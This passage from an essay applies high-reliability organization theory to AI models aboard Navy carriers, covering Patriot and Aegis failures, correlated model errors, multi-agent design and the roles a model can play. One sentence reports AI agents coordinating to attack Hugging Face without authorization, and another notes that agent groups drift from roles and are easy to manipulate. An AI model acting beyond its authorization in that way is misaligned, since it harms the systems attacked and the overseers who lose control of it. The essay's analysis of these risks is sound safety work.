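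Ding's theory may also be closer to the high-reliability school than he suggests. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 soldiers in Saudi Arabia, because of a timing error that grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding says that a better Army culture could not have prevented this. But if the contractor's engineers count as part of the organization, then the organization found a small failure and did too little about it, which preoccupation with failure is meant to prevent.

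### Knowledge that stays ashore

In most of these cases, somebody ashore knew about the fault or could have learned about it by asking the people who used the system. The contractors had written the software and could read it. More contact between sailors and engineers would have helped them share what they already knew.

If the crew had better contact with the company that supplies a language model, they would learn how the company trained and tested it. But nobody at the company or aboard knows how the model will behave on a particular deck until somebody tests it there.

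The Navy would also have much less influence over a general-purpose model than it had over Aegis, for which it wrote the contract and reviewed the requirements, even if badly. A company that sells one model to millions of customers is unlikely to redesign it to fix a handler's complaints about its parking plans. Ding notes that commercial firms have more experience revising software continuously, which could make them safer suppliers, but that incorporating military experience into off-the-shelf products may be prohibitively expensive.

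Continuous revision also works differently for models. During the airlift, growing numbers of flights overloaded the planning software. The developers rehearsed changes on a separate copy and corrected the software within 12 hours. They understood the code they were editing, but retraining a model to address one complaint can break answers that used to be right. The Navy could still use the Kabul method for the software it builds around a model, such as the menus, displays and fixed rules. It would own that code, and sailors could help design it from the start.

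### Opaque colleagues

A good objection to worrying about opaque AI components is that crew members already depend on people whose minds they do not understand. No officer can explain why a particular sailor misread a weight board. The decisions of the most trusted people aboard may be the hardest to explain, since the experts in the 1987 study relied on intuition built up over many years. By this reasoning, if a carrier can be reliable with several thousand minds that nobody understands, one more opaque component should not matter.

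Crews can rely on a part they can't explain, as the objection holds, but when that part is a colleague, they can usually predict the errors. A chief knows roughly what a tired 20-year-old gets wrong because he was once in that position, and he can hear doubt in a voice. A person who makes a frightening mistake usually remembers it, while a model that isn't updated during the deployment makes the same mistake the next day unless somebody changes what surrounds it.

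People also join a crew one at a time, so the rest need not share one person's misconception. Suppose each of 40 sailors has a one-in-100 chance of holding a dangerous misconception about parking aircraft. On average 0.4 of them will have it, and the rest can correct anyone who does. If all 40 instead rely on a model with a one-in-100 chance of the same flaw, the average number of sailors with the wrong idea is still 0.4. But if the model has the flaw, all 40 get the wrong advice, and so does every other ship that uses the model.

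People are less independent than this contrast suggests. Several of the Vincennes's crew, under the same stress and looking at the same displays, wrongly reported that an aircraft was descending. An engineer can also ask a model ten thousand questions overnight and record every answer, which would be impossible with a colleague. After enough testing, a crew could know the errors of a model that no longer changes better than those of a sailor who arrived last week.

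So the comparison with people doesn't settle whether a crew can be reliable with an opaque model. Nobody seems to have lived with a crew that uses a language model to find out. Bourrier, in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, credits the Berkeley group with spurring close observation of normal operations, and the same method would suit this question.

### Organizations made of AI agents

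Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, include resilience, as Weick and Sutcliffe describe it, among the principles that human organizations offer for designing groups of AI agents. They argue that designers can't simply copy these principles, because agents lack the experience that shaped human cooperation. Agents also don't consistently keep to their assigned roles over long exchanges, and groups of them are easier to manipulate than a single model.

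Their proposals concern how to divide tasks, add agents and manage them. They present these as preliminary accounts, and they define a good principle as one that improves average performance over a set of tasks:

E[R(S; H)] > E[R(S; H₀)]

Average performance can hide the failures that a carrier's crew worries about. Suppose a new way of organizing a system of agents raises the share of tasks they finish from 90 to 95 percent, but also raises the rate of catastrophic errors from one in 10,000 tasks to one in 1,000. The new arrangement scores higher if the measure counts only finished tasks, but the old one was better if each catastrophe cancels the value of more than about 56 finished tasks.

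Good coordination doesn't make a group of agents a high-reliability organization. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face shared information and divided up work to do something nobody had authorized. The carrier practices assume that the people who notice a problem want operations to be safe. Engineers would have to establish separately that agents share that goal before having them check one another.

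### Adviser, data source or actor

How much of this matters on a particular ship depends on what the model does there.

| Role | Example | What the crew has to know | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A parking plan that the handler reviews | The job, well enough to reject a bad plan | Too little time or too much trust |
| Data source | Aircraft positions on every display | How often the data are wrong, and what other evidence would reveal it | Everybody has the same wrong picture |
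| Actor | An uncrewed aircraft that steers itself around the deck | Which actions it can take, and where it can safely stop | An error takes effect before anyone can review it |

The knowledge condition is easiest to meet when the model is an adviser, because a handler who knows decks can judge a parking plan without understanding the model. Rochlin's warnings then become the main concern, because the handler could lose the skill or the time to judge the plans. Once nobody has time to review them, the model is in practice an actor, even if the Navy still calls it an adviser.

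When a model serves as a data source, people may rely on it without knowing. Even if they are expert in their own jobs, they can make bad decisions if it gives them a false picture of the situation. Leveson and colleagues offer the most useful guidance for this role because their method involves looking for missing feedback.

For a component that acts, much depends on whether it has a safe state to fall back on. Leveson and colleagues argue that a junior sailor's order to abort a landing is nearly always safe because few other aircraft are near a carrier. But at busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. An uncrewed aircraft that stops when unsure could be safe in a corner of the deck but dangerous in the landing area when jets overhead are short of fuel.

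Perrow's doubts apply most strongly to air defence, where there may be no safe state. The decision to fire is hurried and hard to understand, and the case for automation is also strongest there. Letting an opaque model fire by itself would require strong evidence from tests that resemble combat, since neither the crew's expertise nor a halt rule could reliably make up for its mistakes.
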